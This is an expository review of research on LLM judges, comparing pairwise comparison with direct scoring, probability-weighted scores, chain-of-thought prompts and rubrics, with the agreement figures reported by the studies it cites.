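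A change in wording can matter as much as a change in format. Shi and colleagues wrote a second comparison prompt that asks the judge to check facts and prefer brief replies. It raised the open models' average agreement only from 72.3% to 73.7%, but it raised Mistral-7B's from 47.0% to 61.2% and Llama-3-8B's from 60.1% to 72.3%. It lowered agreement on MT-Bench from 74.6% to 70.9% and raised it on LLMBar-Adversarial from 61.7% to 67.8%, above the 65.0% for scoring. Scoring's one win in the open models' columns therefore depends on the comparison prompt. A scoring prompt with the same additions might have improved too.

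### Does a standard of good work close the gap?

If scoring does worse because the judge lacks a reference point, including an example of a good answer in the prompt should help scoring more than comparison. In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write an answer to each instruction and told the judges to treat it as such an example. Agreement for the open models rose to 79.1% with comparison and 73.6% with scoring. Both formats improved by about six points, and the gap between them widened from 4.5 points to 5.5.

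The gap narrowed on InstruSum, from 9.4 points to 7.1, and on MT-Bench, from 6.2 to 3.6, but doubled on HREF, from 4.8 to 9.6. On some tasks, then, a reference answer seems to replace part of what a second candidate provides. But a single good answer shows only the top of the scale, whereas the participants who rated applicants in Hsee and colleagues' experiment had learned both ends.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) told judges more about the grading scale. Their dataset contains replies in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded each reply from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone (which includes helpfulness), local tone and local accuracy. Eight judges, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, received a detailed description of all five grades. In one version they also received three graded examples, one poor, one middling and one good.

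In this experiment, the alternative to scoring was the hybrid format, in which the judge sees both replies but still grades each. Whitehouse and colleagues call this "pairwise", although the judge never chooses. They inferred a win, a loss or a tie from the grades, so chance level is about a third. Averaged over the eight judges, the results were:

| | Match with people's win, loss or tie | Match with people's grades (F1) |
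|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 41.5% | 26.5 |
| One reply at a time, with three graded examples | 41.7% | 30.6 |
| Both replies in one prompt | 56.8% | 35.9 |

F1 here measures how well a judge reproduces people's grades, weighting each of the five grades equally, with 100 for a perfect match. The examples raised F1 by about four points but barely improved agreement on preferences. One likely reason is that examples shift all of a judge's grades in the same direction. If the judge's grades were too high, it may lower both grades in a pair by a point, which brings them closer to people's grades but leaves the preference unchanged.

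Describing the five grades also had a small effect. When Whitehouse and colleagues removed the descriptions and left only the labels, agreement with people's preferences fell from 41.5% to 39.1% for single replies and from 56.8% to 55.8% for replies shown together. Knowing the usual range removed the difference for Hsee's CD players, but neither descriptions nor examples came close to removing it for these judges.

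The hybrid format also helps explain why comparison has an advantage. Judges may benefit from seeing both replies, or from avoiding the error of turning an impression into a number. The judges in *MENLO* had to produce numbers in every version, so their 15-point gain must come from seeing both replies. Shi and colleagues' results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because their comparison prompt both showed the replies together and replaced scoring with a choice.

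Some of the gain from pairwise comparison in *MENLO* may come from matching the human procedure. The annotators saw both replies together before grading them and may have given different grades simply to record a preference, which a judge that sees only one reply cannot do. The same caveat applies to MT-Bench and InstruSum, where people chose between two texts.

### Summaries against replies

Shi and colleagues found that comparison helped more on summaries than on chatbot replies. The gap was 9.4 points on InstruSum and 6.2 on MT-Bench for the open models, and 10.3 and 5.3 for the OpenAI models. In the 2023 table, every model except FlanT5-11B also gained more from comparison on SummEval than on TopicalChat.

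Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, found the opposite with a newer small model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. They tested scoring against PairS, a method that ranks texts through pairwise comparisons. On SummEval, the average rank correlation was 36 with comparison and 34 with scoring (multiplied by 100, as before). On TopicalChat, it was 49 with comparison and 35 with scoring. With Mistral-7B, the correlation was 25 for both formats on SummEval, but on TopicalChat it was 38 with comparison and 25 with scoring.

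The scoring prompt helps explain why the gap on SummEval nearly vanished. Lawrence and colleagues used G-Eval's detailed prompt for ordinary scoring, whereas Liusie and colleagues used a plain one. Full G-Eval, which adds probability-weighted scores, brought Llama-3-8B to 45 on dialogue, only four points below comparison. So these experiments do not show that comparison has a greater advantage on summaries in general than on replies. Comparison may do better on InstruSum because the judge has to check each summary against a specific request about length, style or focus, and seeing two summaries side by side can make it obvious which one fails to meet the request. The general qualities judged in SummEval produce fewer such obvious differences.

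Lawrence and colleagues also built a way to score a text through comparisons. For each article, the model first writes the worst and the best summary it can, and then three of intermediate quality. These five summaries serve as fixed points numbered 1 to 5. The judge compares the summary under evaluation with each of them and answers "Better", "Worse" or "Similar", and the score is

s = Σ i × (P(better than i) − P(worse than i)), for i from 1 to 5

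A summary that is certainly better than the first three of the five and worse than the last two gets 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3, and one that is certainly better than all five gets 15. With Llama-3-8B, this method reached 37 on SummEval and 46 on TopicalChat, close to the results of comparing the candidates with each other. On HANNA, a set of short stories, it reached 43, compared with 30 for PairS and 25 for ordinary scoring.

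These results suggest that a second text can be useful even when it isn't one of the candidates. Unlike Shi and colleagues' method, this one uses references that cover the whole range of quality, and the judge makes a choice for each reference instead of giving a number. It takes more work than ordinary scoring because it requires five summaries for each article and five comparisons for each candidate.

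### Stronger judges

Liusie and colleagues suspected that scoring works only in large models. When they gave ChatGPT the same plain scoring prompts, it reached an average correlation of 52.1 on TopicalChat, slightly above the best small model using comparison (51.4). If models gain the ability to score as they get larger, the advantage of comparison should shrink with stronger judges.

The gap between comparing and scoring shrank at first. FlanT5-3B and Llama2-chat-13B were close to guessing when they scored summaries with a plain prompt, while GPT-4's scores for MT-Bench answers did as well as its comparisons whenever it named a winner. Later results did not continue the trend. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the average gap is 4.5 points for the open models and 6.9 for the OpenAI models. The difference between the two groups is sharper when measured by errors. The open models disagreed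 with people on 27.7% of pairs when comparing and 32.2% when scoring, about one-sixth more. The OpenAI models disagreed on 13.1% and 20.0%, about one-half more. The second ratio is uncertain because the models were not exactly matched and the treatment of ties is unclear, but there is no sign in it that the gap was closing.

The benefit of pairwise comparison does not shrink in *MENLO* either. Seeing both replies raised agreement with people's preferences by 16.6 points for Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, and by 17.5 for GPT-4.1. Llama-3.3-70B gained 18.0 points, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 10.5. Of the three OpenAI models, o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, gained the least, at 13.7 points.

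A stronger judge may also benefit more from a second text. Lawrence and colleagues found that ordinary scoring on SummEval was no better with Llama-3.1-8B than with Llama-3-8B (32 and 33), although the newer model did better on a general knowledge test. With their five reference summaries, the correlation rose from 37 for the older model to 45 for the newer one. Both models are small, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

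Comparison can be unreliable even when the judge is a strong model. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested judges on software engineering tasks, including summaries of code. On code translation, the two best methods, both using GPT-4o, chose correctly on only about 65% of pairs, and most methods fell below 50%. Many also changed their choice when the order of the two answers was swapped. The methods that did well at comparing were largely those that did well at scoring, so the results are more a reason to distrust judges on technical material than a reason to prefer scoring.

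Two papers from 2026 use more recent judges, though neither measures agreement with human preferences. In *RankJudge* (2026), judges evaluated 100 pairs of synthetic conversations, with one good and one flawed conversation in each pair. When the judges scored each conversation separately, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the good ones over 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges rated them less than 1 point higher. With a 4-point gap, the flawed conversation would rarely score higher by chance, so a strong judge may not need a comparison when one text has a definite flaw. Comparing the conversations directly still distinguished the judges more clearly than separate scoring did.

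*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by contrast, found that judges' comparisons predicted the capabilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 more accurately than their scores did. The judges came from the strongest models of the preceding half-year. The median difference in squared error between the two formats was 0.78, while replacing one strong judge with another typically changed the error by only 0.30. For distinguishing between highly capable models, the choice of format therefore mattered more than the choice among the top three judges.

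## How much of the gap comes from ties and coarse scores?

Most judges score in whole numbers, which are often too coarse to show a small preference between two texts. Direct scoring might therefore do worse than pairwise comparison because it gives equal scores to texts that the judge could rank correctly. If so, finer scores would close the gap, even with each text still scored on its own.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Two summaries have true qualities of 3.6 and 3.9, and the judge's score for each has an error of 0.5. Scores with decimals put the better summary ahead about 66% of the time. If the judge rounds to whole numbers, the chances of each score are:

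| Score | Summary of quality 3.6 | Summary of quality 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 41% | 21% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 12% |

The summaries tie about 45% of the time. The better one gets the higher score 40% of the time and the worse one 15%, so if a coin toss settles the ties, accuracy is about 62%. The unrounded scores would have put the better summary ahead on 59% of the tied pairs, compared with 50% for the coin toss, so rounding lowers overall accuracy by about 4 points. That explains only 4 of the 15 points between direct scoring and comparison, which reached 77% in the same example.

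Rounding reduces accuracy much more when the judge is precise. With an error of 0.1 instead of 0.5, unrounded scores are right 98% of the time. After rounding, both summaries get a 4 in 84% of cases, and accuracy falls to 58%. The less precise judge is more accurate after rounding, because its larger errors more often give the summaries different scores. A tie rate alone therefore doesn't show how much information the scores have lost, which also depends on how well the judge could have ordered the tied texts.

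### How often scores tie

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores that 12 open models gave to pairs of replies to 5,000 prompts with GPT-4's preferences. When Llama 3 70B used a scale from 1 to 5, the reply GPT-4 preferred scored higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied in 42.5%. With a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%. If a tie counts as half a match, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 71% to 75%.

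The longer scale cut InternLM2.5 20B's ties from 69% to 34%, but agreement stayed at 51% because the finer scores broke ties almost at random.

One cause of ties is that scores cluster near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected replies an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports the same clustering in some newer models when they judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Scores from Qwen3-235B were concentrated near 10, while those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models covered much of the scale.

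The most direct evidence on what ties cost comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. In best-of-n selection, a system generates several replies to one prompt and a judge picks the one to keep. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of replies in both formats, with scores from 0 to 100 and a comparison prompt that allowed ties:

| | Tie rate | Agreement | Tie-adjusted agreement | Recovery |
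|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

"Agreement" here means agreement with stored reference scores for the replies. Landesberg treats those scores as a proxy for quality, so the measure doesn't directly show agreement with people. It covers only pairs without a tie in either the judge's verdicts or the reference scores. Tie-adjusted agreement also counts the judge's ties, at half credit. For scoring, that is roughly 0.40 × 75.2% + 0.60 × 50%, or 60%.

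Recovery is 0% if the judge picks replies no better than random, and 100% if it always picks the one with the higher reference score. If random picks had an average quality of 0.70 and perfect picks 0.80, GPT-5 would reach about 0.72 by scoring and 0.76 by comparing. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary reply against a deliberately unhelpful one.

On 3,662 of the pairs, the direct scores tied even though the reference scores differed. Pairwise comparison picked a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. By a rough calculation, these pairs account for about 16 of the 20 points that comparison added to tie-adjusted agreement.

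Landesberg concludes that much of the problem with ties arises because the output is coarse, not because the judge can't tell the replies apart. But the comparison prompt showed GPT-5 the other reply, so it may have detected differences that it had missed when scoring. A better test is to break the ties without showing the judge the other reply. Landesberg did this in a pilot with 500 prompts by averaging five scores for each reply. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. At least in this pilot, most of the ties had no underlying preference that repeated scoring could reveal.

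### Why a finer scale is not enough

The simplest remedy is a scale with more numbers, but a judge may not use them. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note that models asked for a score from 0 to 100 often choose multiples of 5 or 10. They suggest that bias in the training data contributes. In Dolma, a large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent.

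Wang and colleagues compared a scale from 1 to 9 with one from 1 to 99 on RewardBench. When they took GPT-4o's most likely score as its answer, the finer scale increased ties from 17% to 20% and reduced agreement from 84.0% to 81.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%, but agreement hardly changed (72.2% and 72.0%).

A new scale can also change the judgments themselves. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same replies on 13 scales, then converted the scores to a 0-to-100 range. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 for the 0-to-5 scale, 93.3 for the 0-to-100 scale, and 88.3 for the 0.3-to-0.7 scale. Across the 12 other scales, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the same reply's score on the 0-to-5 scale. Rounding alone can't explain differences that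 large, because the steps on a 0-to-5 scale are worth 20 points each, so rounding to the nearest step moves a score by at most 10.

A shift that affected every reply equally would leave the judge's preferences unchanged, and Kim and colleagues did not measure preferences between replies. Still, a finer scale may not record the same judgments in more detail.

### Probability-weighted scores

A judge's score of 4 may hide a useful distinction between a 4 that was almost a 5 and one that was almost a 3. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed recovering this distinction from the probabilities the model gives to each possible score. They noticed that one score, such as 3 out of 5, often dominated, and that models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

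Suppose a judge is about to score two summaries from 1 to 5, and its probabilities at that point are:

| Score | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The most likely score for both is 4, a tie. To get the probability-weighted score, one multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results:

A: 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2

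B: 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.8

The judge now prefers A. Unlike repeated sampling, this takes one call per summary and always gives the same result for the same probabilities.

If the model also gives some probability to words that aren't scores, one should divide the weighted sum by the total probability of the scores, as with the labels A and B in a comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that G-Eval omits this step, which can change the result. If 10% of the probability for A went to other words, A's sum without the division would be 0.9 × 4.2, or 3.78, and A would lose to B.

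The apparent benefit of weighting depends on the measure. On SummEval, weighting raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings only from 0.502 to 0.514, and it lowered Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and a tied pair counts as neither. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours whole-number scores, because a judge that ties on difficult pairs avoids putting them in the wrong order.

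Wang and colleagues made the fullest test. They compared the most likely answer with the probability-weighted one in direct scoring, pairwise comparison and the hybrid format. Weighting gave higher agreement in 92 of 120 cases. The results without a request for reasoning, on the scale from 1 to 9, include:

| | GPT-4o, most likely | GPT-4o, weighted | Llama-3.1-8B, most likely | Llama-3.1-8B, weighted |
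|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | | | | |
| Direct scoring | 84.0% | 88.0% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Hybrid format | 87.4% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Pairwise comparison | 89.7% | 90.5% | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| **MT-Bench** | | | | |
| Direct scoring | 80.5% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Hybrid format | 86.5% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 81.2% |
| Pairwise comparison | 85.6% | 85.9% | 63.0% | 76.5% |

Using weighted scores instead of the most likely scores raised GPT-4o's direct scoring accuracy on RewardBench by four points, and nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the weighted score was higher for the preferred reply 72% of the time. That is 22 points better than a coin toss on 17% of the pairs, or 3.7 points overall. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

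Pairwise comparison also produces ties when the judge's choice changes with the order of the replies. Weighting by probability helps here too, because a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. Wang and colleagues tested this with a comparison prompt that allowed ties. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner, instead of picking a winner in each order first.

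Asking the judge to explain its judgment before scoring reduces the benefit of weighting. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's distribution over scores for RewardBench replies had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once the judge has written that a reply misses the main point, a low score is almost certain, and the probabilities no longer reflect the other explanations it might have written. Averaged over four judges, dropping the explanation raised agreement in direct scoring on RewardBench by 6.5 points with weighted scores and by 1.4 points with the most likely score.

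Explanations helped comparison in most cases, especially with the three small judges. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt for each format, and none of their judges was trained to reason at length before answering.

### What remains of the advantage

Weighting roughly halved GPT-4o's gap between scoring and comparison, from 5.7 points to 2.5 on RewardBench and from 5.1 to 2.7 on MT-Bench. If each format uses the better of its two prompts, one with an explanation and one without, comparison leads by 2.5 points on RewardBench and 3.7 on MT-Bench.

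Results from the hybrid format suggest where the remaining lead comes from. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o reached 86.8% with weighted scores when it saw both replies and 83.2% when it saw one at a time. Weighted scores are fine-grained, so coarse scores can't explain the difference, and seeing the other reply must have helped. On RewardBench, seeing both replies made almost no difference once the scores were weighted (87.6% and 88.0%). The lead there came from asking for a choice instead of two numbers.

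With the better prompt for each format, weighted scoring beat weighted comparison by 0.5 to 8.2 points on both benchmarks for three small judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B (which was trained specifically to judge). Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be more capable to make use of two replies in one prompt. So the large advantage that Liusie and colleagues found for comparison over plain scoring doesn't hold in general for small models.

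Licht and colleagues found that weighted scoring did as well as comparison, or better, even with large open models. They measured three features of political texts: fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. People had compared the texts in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into reference scores. The judges scored texts from 1 to 9 or compared the same pairs as the people had. With five examples in the prompt, the rank correlations with the reference scores were:

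| | Fear of immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted scoring | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, comparing | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, weighted scoring | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Scoring achieved this although the human reference came from comparisons, which should have favoured comparison if anything. On single pairs, the larger model's formats were level, each agreeing with people on 77%, 81% and 67% of pairs for the three features. Without weighting, comparison did better than scoring. (Pairwise data also proved useful for training small models to score.)

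These tasks probably suit scoring better than judging replies does. A judge can recognise an attack on an opponent from a single advertisement, but it may need a second summary to notice what the first leaves out. The texts in a pair also don't answer the same prompt, so comparing them point by point helps less.

Results for summaries and stories are mixed. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B, weighting lowered the average rank correlation on SummEval from 34 to 32 (multiplied by 100), which widened comparison's small lead over scoring. On the HANNA stories, weighting raised the correlation from 25 to 38, which put scoring well ahead of comparison.

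Weighting can also reduce agreement. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests on ten sets of pairs, it raised average agreement from 76% to 80% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 74% to 80% for Microsoft's Phi-4, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. Ties in the unweighted scores were broken by coin toss. Qwen3 14B reached 78% when it was asked only whether a reply was good and the probability of "yes" was used as the score. Developers should therefore check weighted scores on a sample of known preferences before relying on them.

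Even when weighting works, the two formats still disagree. *TrustJudge* measured how often Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its pairwise choices, counting a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a conflict. They conflicted on 23.32% of pairs with whole-number scores from 1 to 5, and on 14.89% with weighted scores from a finer scale. Coarse scores thus explain only about a third of the conflicts, though removing a conflict doesn't show which format was right.

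### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many commercial models provide no token probabilities, or only those of the most likely tokens. Partial access may be enough. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI returned only 20 tokens, and for more than 90% of texts these did not include all nine possible scores. The results were still comparable to those from open models. A missing score usually has a very low probability, so leaving it out changes the average little.

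If the probabilities are unavailable, one can score the text several times with some randomness and average the results, as Liu and colleagues did with 20 samples from GPT-4. In the example above, where the weighted scores were 4.2 and 3.8, a single sample for each summary would put A ahead 45% of the time and produce a tie 42% of the time. Averaging five samples for each, with a coin toss for ties, would favour A about 85% of the time, and averaging 20 would favour it about 98% of the time. But sampling only estimates the judge's own probabilities, so if those favour the wrong summary, more samples make the wrong answer more likely.

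Most of this sampling is wasted on texts that are clearly better or worse than the rest. Landesberg simulated a procedure for choosing among four replies that needs fewer calls. It scores each reply once and stops if the best leads by at least 10 points out of 100. Otherwise it scores the top two again, up to three scores each. Scoring every reply five times gave an improvement of only three points, and this procedure gave 87% of that improvement with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

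Sampling works poorly for Lawrence and colleagues' method of comparing each summary with five synthetic ones. The rank correlation on SummEval was 37.4 with token probabilities, but 21.2 with 10 samples, 30.9 with 100 and 36.4 with 1,000. The method also depends on the synthetic summaries of intermediate quality. With only the worst and best ones, the correlation was 34.8, hardly better than with ordinary scoring.

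For a strong judge choosing between two texts, comparison is usually the better use of a few calls, since comparing them in both orders takes two calls and scoring each text five times takes ten. The case for comparison is weaker with more candidates. In a small test by Landesberg, the judge compared all six pairs among four replies, once each. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% by comparison and 26.2% by scoring. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% by comparison and 79.8% by scoring, and comparison used about twice as many tokens. But in a larger set of 3,741 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 51.3% by comparison and 20.7% by scoring, although hardly any prompt had comparisons for all six pairs. Because GPT-5's recovery by scoring differs so much between the two tests, the smaller one is not enough to show which format is better for choosing among four replies.

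## Do listed aspects or step-by-step reasoning improve the choice?

A pairwise comparison prompt can simply ask which text is better, list aspects to consider, or tell the model to reason step by step. In 2023, Yan and colleagues tested all three prompts on the same pairs as baselines for their own method, structured comparison. They drew about 250 to 290 pairs from each of five datasets, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose, and averaged the results over five rounds.

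### Three prompts that differ by a few words

All three summary prompts ask which summary better covers the most important points without irrelevant details, and add that a good summary is precise and concise. The direct prompt then tells the judge to explain its preference and to write only "A" or "B" on a new line. The second prompt adds a list of aspects for the judge to consider. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt tells the judge to take a deep breath, think step by step and compare the two summaries before choosing.

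Direct prompting differs little from chain-of-thought because it also asks for an explanation first, and its answer template has a slot for a "step by step comparison". In the summary prompts, the main difference is that direct prompting asks for the preference and the reasons together, so a judge may name a winner in its first sentence and justify that choice in the rest. For helpfulness, the direct prompt also asks for a comparison first.

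The aspects came from PaLM 2. In one version, it proposed new aspects for every pair. In the other, it extracted aspects from 50 pairs per task and merged them into five, which Yan and colleagues then used for every pair. Neither version was consistently better. Agreement with people was:

| | Reddit summaries | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct prompting | 62.89% | 61.39% | 58.40% |
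| GPT-3.5, listed aspects | 62.50% | 62.55% | 59.20% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 63.67% | 64.48% | 59.00% |
| GPT-4, direct prompting | 66.41% | 64.86% | 62.60% |
| GPT-4, listed aspects | 65.63% | 65.25% | 60.60% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 68.75% | 68.34% | 63.00% |

With one worked example added to the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 reached 69.92% on Reddit and 63.80% on helpfulness. With a majority vote over eight sampled answers, it reached 71.67% and 64.00%.

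### Which differences are larger than chance?

A sample of 250 pairs gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 250, this is 0.030, or 3 percentage points. Averaging five rounds doesn't reduce it, because each round uses the same pairs.

Two prompts tested on the same pairs share much of this error, so a difference between them can be meaningful even if it is smaller than 3 points. It depends on how many choices changed and how many of the changes were improvements. GPT-4's Reddit results correspond to 170 correct choices out of 256 with direct prompting, 168 with listed aspects and 176 with chain-of-thought. (Yan and colleagues list 259 pairs for Reddit and 256 for CNN/Daily Mail, but the percentages fit only if those two numbers are exchanged.)

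None of the differences for listed aspects passes this test. Over both sets of summaries, GPT-4 was right on 338 of 515 pairs with direct prompting and on 337 with listed aspects. The largest change in the table is a loss of five pairs on helpfulness. Even if only five choices changed, all for the worse, five flips of a fair coin would all land the same way about 6% of the time.

The evidence for chain-of-thought is somewhat better. It raised the number of summary pairs that GPT-4 judged correctly from 338 to 353 out of 515. That gain is statistically significant if the two prompts led to different choices on fewer than about 50 pairs, which is possible but far from certain. On the Reddit pairs alone, the gain of six would be significant only if chain-of-thought corrected six errors and introduced none. On helpfulness, the gain was one pair. All six chain-of-thought differences in the table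 are positive, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same pairs, so the six results are not independent.

One gain outside the table is clearly too large to attribute to chance. On TREC News, where the judge picks the article more relevant to a query, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52.00% with direct prompting to 59.64%. This gain would be statistically significant even if the prompts had led to different choices on a third of the pairs. The texts were the longest in the study, and direct prompting did little better than guessing. The direct prompts for TREC News and helpfulness both ask for a comparison first, so the wording of the prompts can't explain why TREC News gained 7.6 points and helpfulness gained 0.4.

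### How a list of aspects can fail

A list of aspects gives the judge things to check but doesn't show how the texts differ. In the kitten example, "coverage" might remind the judge to check for missing information, but the judge still has to notice that only Summary 1 mentions the agency's disclaimer. If it overlooked the disclaimer without the list, adding "coverage" may not help much.

A list may also repeat what the judge has already been told. The summary prompts ask about important points and irrelevant details before any aspects appear, so "coverage" and "conciseness" add little. The list doesn't settle conflicts between aspects either. Summary 1 covers more and Summary 2 is shorter, so the judge still has to decide whether coverage or conciseness matters more. If it treats five aspects as equally important when people mostly cared about one, the list could make its choice worse.

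Reasoning step by step can at least lead the judge to describe the differences between two replies, but the description may be wrong. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the judge first describes a property as shared by both and later counts it as a strength of only one. Structured comparison is meant to prevent such contradictions.

### Larger tests of the same ideas

Lee and colleagues tested similar prompt changes on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, which reduces the standard error to about 0.7 or 0.8 points. Their prompts also differ more clearly, because PaLM 2 gave an explanation before its choice only when they asked for chain-of-thought.

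They also varied the instructions. The short version only asks which text is better. For summaries, the detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each, so it is a list of aspects with explanations. Agreement with people was:

| | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% |
| Short instructions, chain-of-thought | 77.5% | 69.1% |
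| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% |
| Detailed instructions, chain-of-thought | 78.0% | 67.8% |

Chain-of-thought added 1.4 points on summaries and 1.3 on helpfulness with the short instructions, but only 0.6 and 0.2 with the detailed ones. Detailed instructions helped on summaries and made no real difference on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that judging summaries benefits more from guidance because it is more complex. Another possible reason is that the detailed instructions resemble the written ones given to the people who labelled the Reddit summaries, so the judge could learn what those people had been told to look for. The crowdworkers who chose the more helpful replies had received little guidance, so there may have been less to include in a prompt.

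Worked examples did not help on either task. With detailed instructions, agreement on summaries fell from 77.4% with no examples to 69.8% with eight. Lee and colleagues tested whether a poorly chosen example was to blame by trying ten examples, each on its own with the short instructions. The best one only matched the 76.1% agreement reached without examples.

Sampling several rationales also lowered agreement, in contrast to Yan and colleagues' result. When Lee and colleagues averaged the preferences from 16 rationales, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with slight randomness and to 72.8% with the most. They suspect that randomness produced poorer rationales.

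Small gains in agreement may still matter for training. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers that differed only in the prompt used to label their training data. People preferred summaries from the model whose labelling prompt used detailed instructions and chain-of-thought 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. But this comparison covers only two models, and the preferred summariser's reward model agreed with people less often than the other's did (74.2% against 77.9%).

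A newer test found no overall benefit from asking for chain-of-thought reasoning. When Shi and colleagues told their 11 open models to explain before choosing, rather than not to explain at all, average agreement with people fell from 72.3% to 71.2%. Agreement fell on four of the five datasets, including the summaries, where it dropped from 70.2% to 69.1%, and rose only on MT-Bench, by 0.8 points. Together with the PaLM 2 results, this suggests that telling an ordinary model to reason raises or lowers its agreement with people by about a point.

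The form of the reasoning can matter more than whether the judge reasons at all. Shi and colleagues also tested PrePair, in which the judge lists the drawbacks of each text separately and then compares the two. PrePair raised agreement from 61.7% to 71.5% on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse replies are superficially appealing. It lowered agreement by 2.0 points on MT-Bench and by 1.4 points on the summaries.

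### Rubrics and checklists

Much recent work replaces short aspects with a rubric, a list of specific requirements for the task. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric helps slightly. Average agreement was 73.3% when the judge wrote its own reference answer before comparing, and 74.6% when it also wrote a list of criteria for the particular instruction. Agreement rose on all five datasets, by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

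A poor rubric can do far more harm than Yan and colleagues' aspects did. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested judges on about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. With a rubric, the judge checks each reply against each requirement, and the reply with the higher weighted total wins. Agreement with people was:

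| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Rubric written from the user's request alone | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample replies | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Refined rubric | 73.7% | 70.9% |

With rubrics, the judge also checks each reply separately instead of choosing between them. But the first two kinds of rubric use the same checking procedure, and for GPT-4o, seeing sample replies recovered 9.5 of the 11.9 points lost. Most of the loss therefore came from the requirements, not the change in format.

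The refinement process narrows requirements that are too general to tell replies apart. If more than two of eight sample replies meet a requirement, a model splits it into more specific ones. "Gives accurate advice", for example, might become several specific facts that the advice should include. The process also removes duplicates and requirements that favour a weak model's reply over a strong model's. On a second dataset, this increased the average rubric from about 7 requirements to about 20.

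Extra requirements help only if they add new information. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, which falls as the combined evidence from the requirements becomes stronger relative to their combined noise. If m requirements are equally informative and have equal weight, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their formula implies that together they are worth

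m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent requirements. With a correlation of 0.5, five requirements are worth 1.7 independent ones and twenty are worth only 1.9. Weights that correct for such overlap raised GPT-4o's agreement from 71.2%, with equal weights, to 73.7%.

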